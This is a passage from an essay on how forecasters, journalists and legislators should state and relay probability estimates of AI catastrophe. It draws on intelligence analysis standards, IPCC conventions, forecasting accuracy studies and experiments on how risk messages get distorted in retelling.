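| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45 to 55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
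| Likely, or probable | 55 to 80% | Likely, or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80 to 95% | Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95 to 99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The ranges in the British yardstick have gaps between them. Defence Intelligence (2023), the Ministry of Defence branch that developed the first version in the early 2000s, says the gaps avoid a false impression of accuracy. The gaps also leave exactly 50% without a term. "Realistic possibility" is the easiest term to misuse. Someone who calls human extinction a realistic possibility may only mean that people should take it seriously, but a British official who knows the yardstick would take that to mean a chance of 40% or more.

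PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data and because a figure such as 55% might look too precise. ODNI requires analysts who express a likelihood to use the terms in the table, but the directive doesn't forbid adding the percentages.

Both systems treat confidence separately from likelihood. British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low based on their information, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. They also explain what could raise it. American analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers could easily mistake "high confidence" for a high probability.

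Directive 203 also requires analysts to:

- describe how good their sources are;
- separate evidence from assumptions, and explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong;
- consider other explanations and outcomes, especially when an improbable event would have a very large effect;
- say whether a judgement has changed since the last report, and why;
- tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies.

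PHIA's *Common Analytical Standards* (2025) adds that a judgement should contain a hypothesis, a probability in words and a timeframe, so that events could prove it wrong. Evan Hubinger's post about AI killing all humans within ten years meets this standard, except that it gives the probability as a number. Dario Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" lacks a specific hypothesis and a timeframe.

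### The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

Many of these rules respond to mistakes that US agencies made before the invasion of Iraq. In a 2002 estimate, the agencies wrongly stated, "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of mustard gas, sarin and other chemical weapons. They also wrongly judged that "all key aspects" of an offensive biological weapons programme were active.

Readers had little warning of this from the wording. Friedman and colleagues point out that "we assess" and "we judge" imply only that a statement is probably true, which could mean 55% or 95%. Kent had wanted readers to take "we judge" as "probably", or about 75%, but a policymaker in 2002 had no particular reason to know that.

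The basis for the judgements was a bigger problem. Analysts had circumstantial evidence on nuclear weapons and interpreted it in light of Saddam Hussein's past behaviour. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, cite scholars who fault the published reports for not showing how much the conclusion depended on what analysts already believed. Michael Morell, later the CIA's deputy director, thought the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask rigorously how confident they were, rather than reaching the wrong conclusion.

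The estimate did record a dissent from State Department analysts, who disputed the claim that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. Critics say the other agencies should have conclusively rebutted this objection before making such an important judgement, and that the Bush administration should not have acted without an answer to it. Recording the dissent did not settle how much weight readers should give it.

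Congress required common standards in 2004, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007. The current version addresses each weakness by replacing bare verbs with the scale and requiring analysts to identify the assumptions their argument depends on and explain their confidence. Similarly, an AI forecaster whose 20% depends mostly on a belief that alignment will be hard should say so, because readers may otherwise think the number came from experiments.

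The rules haven't always changed how agencies write. A 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election printed a scale of 14 probability terms, but its key judgements used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers couldn't tell whether the NSA thought this was less probable or only thought the evidence was weaker. *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence* (Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin, 2022) reports a survey of 108 intelligence professionals, who strongly endorsed all of the directive's standards but may not always follow them.

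### How much accuracy the words lose

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when words replace numbers. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They replaced each number with the midpoint of its range on a coarser scale, then recalculated the Brier score, which is higher for worse forecasts. The table shows how much worse the average score became.

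| Scale | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven current US terms | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ranges, an alternative US scale | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three ranges, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two ranges, like "we judge" and "we judge that … not" | 31.4% | 562% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their original scores were so good. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen. The score is 0.02², or 0.0004. If the forecast is rounded to the midpoint of the lowest of three equal ranges, the 2% becomes 16.7% and the score rises to 0.028, about 70 times worse, although both forecasts rated the event unlikely. The median losses were smaller, only 1.7% for superforecasters using the current US terms.

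Most forecasters lose very little by using the seven US terms. The terms work less well for the estimates in the AI debate, many of which are close to zero. The AI experts' median of 3% for extinction by 2100 counts as "almost no chance", but the superforecasters' 0.38% is too low for the US scale, which starts at 1%. An analyst would probably use the same term for both, hiding an eightfold difference.

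But the study doesn't show that such fine distinctions are worth keeping. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and nobody has tested whether people can distinguish 0.4% from 3% over 75 years. Even on these short-term questions, the results for the most extreme forecasts were mixed. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts below about 15% into a single range, superforecasters lost a good deal of accuracy, but the typical score across all forecasters improved slightly.

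*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) provides a better test of forecasts made for real decisions. It covers 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa by 15 Canadian government analysts. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability, and two outside experts determined what had happened. In 94% of cases the forecast was on the right side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 if every event had been given the same probability, equal to how often such events happened overall.

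The analysts were too cautious. A forecast of about 90% would have been more accurate for events they gave a 75% chance, and about 10% for events they gave 25%. They were most cautious on hard and important questions. Mandel and Barnes could correct this with a formula, but they advise other organisations not to copy it without studying their own forecasting records. Nobody could make such a correction for extinction forecasts, because there are no outcomes to compare them with.

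The sample leaves out some of the vaguest forecasts. Analysts gave no number to about 16% of their unconditional forecasts, because words such as "could" and "might" were too imprecise. Jacob Coxon's statement that AI "could kill us all" would also have received no number. About a fifth of the numbered forecasts were worded too loosely for anyone to decide whether they had come true. When Mandel and Barnes added rough scores for either group, the results were still good.

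The numbers stayed in internal drafts, so officials who read the finished reports saw only words. Mandel and Barnes later translated 2,013 verbal forecasts into numbers and again found good accuracy and too much caution (*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, 2017).

*The World Is More Uncertain than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found the opposite fault in more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, though two minutes of training helped. The two findings may be compatible, because managers reviewed the Canadian forecasts before release, and Mandel and Barnes suggest that having to defend a forecast to sceptical readers made the analysts careful. Percentages that researchers give in interviews have usually had no such review, so overconfidence seems the more likely problem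 there.

Words like "unlikely" also let readers substitute their own opinions. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* discusses research in which people read intelligence reports and estimated the probabilities the reports implied. Their estimates closely tracked their personal forecasts. The reports may have persuaded some readers, but others may have read their own views into the text. Someone worried about AI and someone who isn't could both think a report that says "unlikely" agrees with them.

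### Three things "confidence" can mean

"Low confidence" can also hide several different problems. Friedman and Zeckhauser, a political scientist and an economist, divide confidence into three parts:

- **Reliability of available evidence:** how far the judgement rests on facts about this case, as opposed to what the analyst assumed beforehand.
- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how widely informed people could disagree about the right probability.
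- **Responsiveness to new information:** how much the estimate might change if analysts kept working on it with the time and money available.

The case of a Syrian nuclear site shows why the first part matters. In 2007 CIA director Michael Hayden told President Bush that analysts were virtually certain the reactor at al-Kibar belonged to a weapons programme. But they couldn't find the other parts of the programme, so Hayden said he had only low confidence in the judgement. Bush decided not to attack, partly because he thought he needed firmer evidence of an imminent threat and partly because there was time to learn more. Israel destroyed the site later that year.

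Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials respond to these distinctions by giving three imaginary decisions to 223 military officers and civilians at the National War College in Washington. In one, analysts put the probability that rebels were holding hostages in a compound at either 60% or 75%. The descriptions also varied in how much reliable evidence there was, how much analysts disagreed, and whether more investigation could change the estimate.

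Each part of confidence affected people's answers separately from the probability. The prospect of new information had about twice as much effect on their wish to wait as on any other answer. The evidence that reliability mattered was slightly weaker, because the effect of reliability on support for acting just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The cases were short and invented, and the researchers say they don't know of any real decision in which officials discussed all three parts together.

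For human extinction from AI, the first two parts are easy to rate. The evidence is mostly indirect, and informed people disagree enormously. The third is less obvious. The Forecasting Research Institute expected that the answer to even its best short-term question would close only about a twentieth of the gap between worried and sceptical forecasters by 2030. If that is right, a government that waits for better estimates may learn little before it has to decide, so low confidence could be a reason not to wait.

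### Conflicting odds before the bin Laden raid

In spring 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to send troops to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. The leader of the CIA team searching for bin Laden put the probability that he was there at 95%. Most advisers said about 80%, Morell said 60%, and the lowest estimate was 30 or 40%. Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion" and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

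Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, think he gave the low figures too much weight. If 40, 60, 80 and 95% all seemed equally credible, he should have averaged them:

(40 + 60 + 80 + 95) / 4 ≈ 69%

The lowest figure arguably deserved less weight than the others because it came from a "red team" whose job was to argue against the evidence. The team leader may have been too attached to a theory after years of pursuing it. Morell distrusted circumstantial evidence after working on the Iraqi weapons question. He told Obama that the advisers had all seen the same intelligence and disagreed because of their past experience.

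Averaging can go badly wrong if people have seen different evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but someone who knew both facts should be more worried than either analyst. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, multiplying the odds gives

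(0.30/0.70) × (0.40/0.60) ÷ (0.05/0.95) ≈ 5.4

or a probability of about 84%.

AI forecasters are probably more like Obama's advisers. They can read most of the same research, although company insiders may know of results that outsiders don't. The forecasters differ mainly in their starting assumptions. Before averaging their figures, a lawmaker should still ask what each person has seen and whether each figure already allows for other people's opinions, as Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20% does.

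In an interview with WUSF (2014), Friedman said the advisers should have given Obama one likelihood, a weighted average of their views, and separately told him how confident they were in it. A single estimate suits a president who has to say yes or no, but a newspaper reporting on AI has no such decision to make, and it should print the separate estimates because its readers need to see the disagreement.

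Obama ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. This doesn't prove that the people who said 95% had judged the evidence best, since events with a 40% chance often happen. Obama was willing to act at 50%, so whether the figure was 50% or 69% didn't change the outcome. By then, further surveillance was unlikely to settle the question, and each week of delay gave bin Laden more time to leave.

### What each scale does to 10 to 20%

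Hinton's public estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity gets a different name on nearly every scale:

| Scale | Term for 10 to 20% |
|---|---|
| Kent, 1964 | "Almost certainly not" up to about 12%, then no term until "probably not" begins at 20% |
| US Directive 203 | "Very unlikely" or "highly improbable" |
| Alternative US scale with seven equal ranges | "Remote" up to 14%, then "very unlikely" |
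| UK Probability Yardstick | "Highly unlikely" |
| IPCC | "Unlikely" |

The US directive would call it "very unlikely", although 20% is also where "unlikely" begins. As with the IPCC's "unlikely", an official could use the term correctly and still leave people thinking Hinton wasn't worried.

Kent wrote in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important is "highly significant", but that calling it "improbable" would probably sound much more negative than the analyst intended. The effect is worse when the chance is 10 to 20% and everyone's life is at stake. A reader might guess too high a number for "very unlikely", as many of Budescu's volunteers did, and still find the sentence reassuring.

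Kent suggested a remedy in his note to readers of the scale. He wanted them to understand that if analysts wrote that Fidel Castro was unlikely to try to shoot down an American spy plane, there was still about a one in four chance that he would. An analyst who held Hinton's public view could do the same for AI by writing, "AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction within 30 years, but we put the chance at 10 to 20%. Our confidence is low, because this judgement depends mostly on reasoning about systems that nobody has built."

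That wording follows Directive 203 by stating the likelihood and the confidence level in separate sentences. It also tells the reader why an event rated very unlikely on the scale still matters. ODNI asks for both because analysts should examine improbable events with very large effects, and readers should receive the message the analyst intended.

### The two systems compared

| | IPCC | US and UK intelligence agencies |
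|---|---|---|
| Scale | Up to ten terms, with overlapping ranges | Seven terms; US ranges meet at the ends and UK ranges have gaps |
| Confidence | Five levels, based on evidence and agreement | Three levels in the UK; no fixed list in the US directive |
| When evidence is weak | Authors withhold a likelihood | Analysts can give a likelihood and say that confidence is low |
| Review | Outside experts and governments comment before publication | Mostly internal, and agencies also grade finished reports against the standards |
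| Main audience | Governments and the public | Officials with decisions to make, often in secret |

For AI, the IPCC's and ODNI's rules differ most when the evidence is weak. An IPCC team would report "limited evidence, low agreement" for human extinction and give no likelihood. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just because they might be wrong, so a US analyst would be expected to choose a likelihood term. Kent's bare "possible" is closer to the IPCC's approach, but he wanted analysts to use it rarely.

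A minister who has to vote on a bill next week is better off with a low-confidence estimate than with none. For a public statement, the IPCC's caution is safer, because people will repeat the likelihood and leave out the confidence. The American rule that the two go in separate sentences prevents confusion for an official who reads the whole page, but it also makes this omission easier, because a reporter can quote the first sentence without the second.

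When a researcher posts a p(doom), no manager reviews it, no red team argues against it, and nobody later checks whether it met a standard. Dan Hendrycks's estimate rose from about 20% to more than 80% in two years. An intelligence analyst would have to explain such a change in the next report, but a researcher can give the new figure without explanation.

A forecaster working alone can easily list the main assumptions, describe the best case against the estimate, and record what has changed since the last one. Outsiders can also check the reasoning more easily than they can check secret intelligence. Forecasters can't judge alone how other people will read a sentence, but before posting it they can repeat Kent's experiment by asking a few colleagues, separately, what number they think it means.

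## Writing and passing on an estimate so that its limits survive

Even when a forecaster follows every official rule for stating an estimate, people who repeat it may drop its deadline or condition. Researchers have measured such losses, mostly with messages about chemicals, medicine and unemployment. Their results help show which parts of an AI estimate need protecting and where to put them.

### What retelling removes

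In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) had people pass on information about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, in 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan's benefits and harms, then discussed it with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on. The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in the conversations and tracked each one.

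In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation and three reached the end, all three distorted. People also added seven new pieces along the way, two of which survived. Across all the chains, a larger share was lost at the start, and after that each piece had about a one in five chance of disappearing at each retelling.

An AI estimate with four qualifiers, such as an event, a deadline, a condition and "I think", would do badly at that rate. If each qualifier had an independent 80% chance of getting through each retelling, the chance that all four survived three retellings would be

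0.8^(4 × 3) ≈ 0.07

or 7%. A reporter with the original text on screen should do much better than someone remembering a conversation, so the real figure is probably higher. But it took only two days for Evan Hubinger's estimate to appear under another man's name with a different deadline.

Alarming statements also lasted longer than reassuring ones. In the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted, about a quarter of the alarming statements and about a ninth of the reassuring ones were left by the tenth person. People who thought triclosan was dangerous tended to drop the reassuring statements, and people who were less worried tended to drop the alarming ones. People passing on an AI estimate are therefore likely to drop a remark such as "today's models are low-risk" early.

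Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, ran a similar test with written messages. Their 154 participants formed 14 chains, seven about nuclear energy and seven about food additives. The messages about nuclear energy, which people dreaded more, became more negative along the chain, while the trend for food additives wasn't statistically significant. Messages about human extinction would presumably change more like those about nuclear energy.

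The chains split in two at the sixth position, and one branch also received the original, balanced articles. That branch had a distortion rate of 20%, compared with 61% in the other, but its messages weren't significantly less negative. With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a modest drop in negativity. It still suggests that linking to the original helps people get the facts right, and that a late correction may not calm them.

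### Press releases and AI summaries

Some exaggeration happens before a journalist is involved. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

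| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, after an exaggerated release | News stories with it, after a release that wasn't exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation presented as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Results from animals or cells applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These figures don't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated news, because an exciting finding might tempt both press officers and reporters to exaggerate. Exaggerated releases didn't get significantly more coverage. Releases with a caveat about cause and effect got into the news 69% of the time, compared with 51% for those without one. Few releases had such a caveat, and the difference could be due to chance, but these figures don't support the fear that caveats put reporters off.

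AI models can also remove limits when they summarise research. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes: a finding about a particular group becomes a statement about everyone, the past tense becomes the present, or a description becomes a recommendation. Shortening "162 researchers gave a median of 10%" to "AI researchers see a 10% risk" makes the first two changes.

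When the models summarised full medical articles, the odds of such a broad claim were nearly five times as high as in human experts' summaries of the same articles. Asking for accuracy didn't help. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When the prompt only asked for a summary, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries had one, and when it also told the model to avoid inaccuracies, 80 did. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

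Peters and Chin-Yee ran their last tests in March 2025, and newer models may do much better or worse. Whichever model wrote a summary, it takes a minute to check the group it describes, its tense and its recommendations against the source.

### Whether a range costs trust

Many experts leave out their uncertainty because they expect people to trust them less if they admit it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested this. In the first, some participants read only a single estimate, for example that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also read either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

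Average trust in the number was 4.52 with no uncertainty stated, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The drop for the range was not statistically significant in that experiment. When the researchers pooled all four experiments, the range reduced trust slightly, and the verbal warning reduced it more than three times as much. Adding only "estimated" made no difference, apparently because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty.

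The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,531 readers of a live article on the BBC News website. Some saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the figure seem less certain but had no measurable effect on trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023).

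All these numbers were statistics about the present, mostly with fairly narrow ranges. A forecast of "between 1% and 35%" might get a different reaction. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) reviews older research on environmental health risks, which is closer to the case of AI risk because participants were judging a possible danger. Between 25 and 49% of them took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, and between 8 and 20% as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Some readers will therefore trust a forecaster less for giving a range, but probably fewer than if the forecaster had added that the number might be wrong.

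In an experiment on AI health advice, *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance* (2026) found that media messages stressing the risks made people see AI as riskier, whether the advice came from a general or a specialist model. The experiment didn't cover catastrophe or test estimates given as ranges, but it suggests that the story around an estimate of AI risk can change how dangerous people think AI is.

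### Eight steps for the forecaster

1. Define the event and give a year. Choose something that people could check, such as the death of a tenth of the world's population.
2. State the conditions, including what you assume governments and companies will do.
3. Give one central figure and a range, and explain what the range means.
4. State your confidence in a separate sentence, along with what the estimate is based on.
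5. Say whether the view is your own or your organisation's.
6. Date it, and explain any change since your last estimate.
7. Say what would make you raise the figure and what would make you lower it.
8. Write one short sentence that stays true when somebody quotes it alone.

A range around a probability needs explaining because the probability already reflects the forecaster's doubts. A range around an unemployment figure covers measurement error, but nobody measures the chance of a catastrophe. The most useful range shows where the estimate would move if researchers settled a particular question, such as whether people can control AI far more capable than themselves.

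In a short sentence, the condition is safest inside the subject, as in "AI built under today's rules has a 5% chance of…", because anyone who wants to remove it has to rewrite the sentence. A condition at the start or end is easy to cut. Jacob Coxon began his statement to the New York City Council with "On the current path", and Fortune's headline left that phrase out by starting a few words later.

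### What a single average can hide

Alex Bates, a health economist by background, shows why the range matters in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022). Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, assuming that somebody builds artificial general intelligence and that the earlier steps have happened. Fourteen of the 42 considered themselves at least marginally expert.

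| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use such AI | 97.2% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI gets an opportunity to cause a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

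Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%. Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. One very low answer makes the whole product tiny, and high answers at other steps can't make up for it, because no probability can exceed 100%.

Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the 5,000 results. That means multiplying them together and taking the 5,000th root, which gives very small results a lot of influence. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The geometric mean is √(0.01 × 0.49) = 7%, but someone who doesn't know which is true faces a (1% + 49%) / 2 = 25% chance of catastrophe.

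By the same reasoning, the overall probability from Bates's simulation is the ordinary average, which should again be about 18.7% because the computer picked each answer independently. The 1.6% is therefore a poor answer to "how likely is a catastrophe?", and Bates accepts that people could argue about whether to bet on it. The essay is more convincing about the spread. "About 19%" and "more likely than not, the risk is under 3%" both describe these simulations accurately, and a reader who saw only one would badly misunderstand the results.

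Mixing people's answers at random also ignores how they are related. For example, someone who expects alignment to be hard may also expect a misaligned AI to be hard to stop. When Bates asked people directly for the overall probability, the average was 23.2%, somewhat higher than the product.

### One estimate, from a hunch to a legislator's question

Lena Ortiz, a safety researcher at Corvid AI (both are invented), starts with a rough belief that there is "maybe a one in ten chance that this goes terribly wrong".

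When she tries to define "terribly wrong", she realises that she is mainly worried about mass death. She chooses an event that survivors could check, in which AI kills at least a tenth of the world's population by the end of 2050. She thinks only superintelligence could do this, and that companies have a 70% chance of building it in time if the rules stay as they are. The risk then depends on how hard it is to control:

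| How control turns out | Her probability | Risk of the catastrophe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Hard, but companies mostly manage | 35% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Today's methods fail | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |

The contributions add up to 11.5% if superintelligence arrives, so her overall probability is 0.70 × 11.5%, or about 8%. Her "one in ten" fell between these two figures because she hadn't noticed that they were answers to different questions. Nearly two-thirds of the total comes from the outcome she considers least likely.

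The same numbers give her a range. If she learned that control was easy, her estimate would fall to 0.70 × 1%, or 0.7%. If she learned that today's methods would fail, it would rise to 0.70 × 50%, or 35%. She publishes 8% and not 8.05%, since decimals would suggest a measurement. She also checks that "one in twelve" sounds right to her. Then she posts this:

> As of 1 December 2026, I think AI built under today's rules has about an 8% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050. I would put it below 1% if I knew that superintelligence was easy to control, and at about 35% if I knew that today's methods would fail. My confidence is low because nobody has built superintelligence and I am reasoning from experiments on weaker models. This is my view, not Corvid's. My figure for human extinction is lower, since most such disasters would leave survivors. I would lower the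 8% if a control method kept working on AI much more capable than the people checking it, and raise it if such methods kept failing. In January I said 5%, and I raised it because of this summer's break-ins by AI agents.

Her first sentence is the one she expects people to quote. Later versions can be shorter, but each has to keep certain parts:

| Version | Wording | What it must keep |
|---|---|---|
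| Headline | Researcher sees 8% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 | One person's view, number, event, year |
| Opening of the story | Lena Ortiz, a researcher at Corvid AI, estimates that AI built under today's rules has about an 8% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Ortiz, who was speaking for herself, has low confidence in the figure, which she says could end up below 1% or at 35% depending on how hard advanced AI is to control. | All of that, plus the condition, the range, her confidence and the fact that she isn't speaking for her company |
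| Legislator's question | In December 2026 one AI researcher estimated an 8% chance that AI built under today's rules will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. What is the government's own estimate, and which change to the rules would reduce the risk most? | One person's view, date, number, event, year, condition |

A headline can omit the condition if the first paragraph states it, but a legislator needs to include it because it covers the rules, which a legislature can change.

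The headline "AI company puts chance of extinction at 8%" is shorter than any of these, but it attributes Ortiz's estimate to her employer, changes the toll from a tenth of humanity to all of it, and omits the deadline. "Up to 35% chance of AI catastrophe, says insider" is more tempting because the 35% is in her post. But that figure is her estimate for a situation she considers unlikely, so anyone who quotes it also has to state the condition.

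### Rules for people who repeat the number

Journalists should keep the event, the year and the person's name or role next to the number, and give the range in figures. A vague warning that the risk may be higher or lower is less informative than a range and, judging by experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, probably reduces trust more. Journalists should also link to the original beside the number, so that people see the link before they repeat the claim. If an AI model drafted the story's summary, an editor should check whether it changed "one researcher" to "researchers" or "estimated" to "will".

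Press officers should follow the same rules, since reporters often work from their text. If Corvid's press office promotes Ortiz's post, it should attribute the estimate to her in the title of the release.

A witness at a hearing can put the short sentence in the written testimony and read it aloud unchanged, so that the transcript and the document match. If a legislator asks for "the risk" without naming an event or a year, the witness should supply both before giving a number. If someone on the committee repeats the estimate wrongly, the witness should correct it immediately, as David Krueger did when Senator Sanders quoted Geoffrey Hinton.

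Witnesses should also bring a second figure for the policy under discussion. Suppose a bill would halve Ortiz's 15% chance that control methods fail, and the other 7.5% moved to "hard, but companies mostly manage". Her estimate would become

0.70 × (0.50 × 0.01 + 0.425 × 0.10 + 0.075 × 0.50) ≈ 0.06

She could then tell the committee that she expects the bill to cut the risk from about 8% to about 6%. That is still a guess, but senators could ask her why she expects a cut of that size.

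Legislative staff should copy the original sentence into the briefing note, with its date and a link. They should count people and surveys, not articles, and ask Lohn's two extra questions about how strong the evidence is on each side. If an estimate is more than a few months old, they can email the forecaster to ask whether it still holds. If a speech has to be shorter, they should cut the number before the condition, leaving a sentence that is vague but true, such as "Some AI researchers fear a catastrophe under today's rules."

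### Which rules already exist

Most of the forecaster's steps come from climate science and intelligence work, where people already have to follow them. The rest are proposals.

| Rule | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| An event and a timeframe that could prove the forecast wrong | Established in British intelligence |
| Confidence separate from likelihood | Established in the IPCC and in US and British intelligence |
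| Basis and main assumptions | Established in the IPCC and US intelligence |
| Explaining changes since the last estimate | Established in US intelligence |
| Conditions | Partly established: the IPCC has authors judge a cause separately from its effect. Naming the assumed policy is a proposal, close to what Eliezer Yudkowsky has asked for. |
| A range | Established in the IPCC. Tying each end to an answer that researchers might find is a proposal. |
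| What would change the estimate | Partly established: British analysts explain what could raise their confidence. Saying what would move the probability itself is a proposal. |
| Personal or institutional view | Proposal, because an agency's report is institutional to begin with but a researcher's post may not be |
| A short sentence that stays true alone | Proposal. Sherman Kent's red notice, which forbade using tables without their warnings, is a precedent. |
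| Rules for people who quote estimates | Proposals, based on the experiments and on real misquotations |

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of threat to humanity. Every source that discussed AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. Few of the people who gave subjective estimates said how uncertain they were. They tended to surround a precise figure with vague language, which sounded cautious but didn't tell readers how wide the range should be.

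Beard and colleagues rated individual judgement high for ease of use, low to medium for rigour and very low for handling uncertainty. They recommend breaking a risk into parts and writing down the reasoning, as Ortiz did. They say a few hours of training can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably. For more important estimates, they favour structured methods such as Delphi, in which experts give answers separately, see one another's reasons and revise. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) had already suggested publishing a measure of confidence with each probability.

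The stated basis of an estimate has to include the numbers that went in as well as the method, because the same method can give very different answers. Two assessments of the risk that laboratory research on flu viruses would start a pandemic used the same simple model, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a reply to the review, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argues that better estimates generally take more work, and that people only sometimes need a probability to make a decision. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox accept the trade-off between rigour and ease, but think their field could easily improve on both.

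They are probably right about individual forecasters, because most people who post a p(doom) have done so little of this that an afternoon's work, such as a three-row table like Ortiz's, would help. Baum's point matters more for expensive exercises. A government shouldn't pay for months of structured forecasting if it would adopt the same policy at 1% and at 20%.

### Objections

Qualifiers might weaken a warning that people need to hear. Coxon's post, which gave no number, drew about ten times as many views as Hubinger's more careful reply. But Coxon posted first and was announcing his resignation, so the wording may have had little to do with the difference.

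The press release figures don't show that caveats reduce coverage, and the triclosan chains suggest that frightening information spreads easily. A condition can also make a warning more useful. "Under today's rules" implies that different rules might lower the risk, while "8% chance of catastrophe" alone might only make people feel helpless. The objection is right about length, since few people will read all eight parts, so the short sentence has to state the event, the year and the condition on its own. This process is unsuitable for an emergency with only minutes to act, but parliaments take months.

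More worryingly, a neat format may make a guess look like a measurement. Beard and colleagues note that the media and policymakers often welcome one person's estimate, especially a famous person's, despite its weaknesses. Ortiz's table could make this worse because it contains arithmetic and somebody could easily describe it as "a new model", although she made up all seven of its inputs.

Rounding the result and writing "in my view" will help a little. Describing the inputs as guesses and refusing to give a figure she can't explain would help more. Some readers will still trust the post too much because it looks careful. Giving only "8%" isn't obviously better, since a bare figure from an AI company's researcher also sounds authoritative, and readers can't find out how little supports it. With the table, a sceptic can ask where the 15% came from.

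Nobody can make everyone follow these rules, and anyone can post "8% chance we all die" on X. But many estimates pass through organizations that set their own standards. A committee clerk can ask witnesses to include the event and year with any probability they submit, an editor can refuse a headline that lacks them, and a research group can require them in its own posts.

Press offices may have improved voluntarily. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report that press releases overstated causation less often after researchers drew attention to the problem, although something else may have produced the change. Forecasters also don't need everyone's cooperation. Sumner and colleagues found that when a press release stayed within the limits of the research, at least four in five news stories did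 too, though no rule required reporters to do so.
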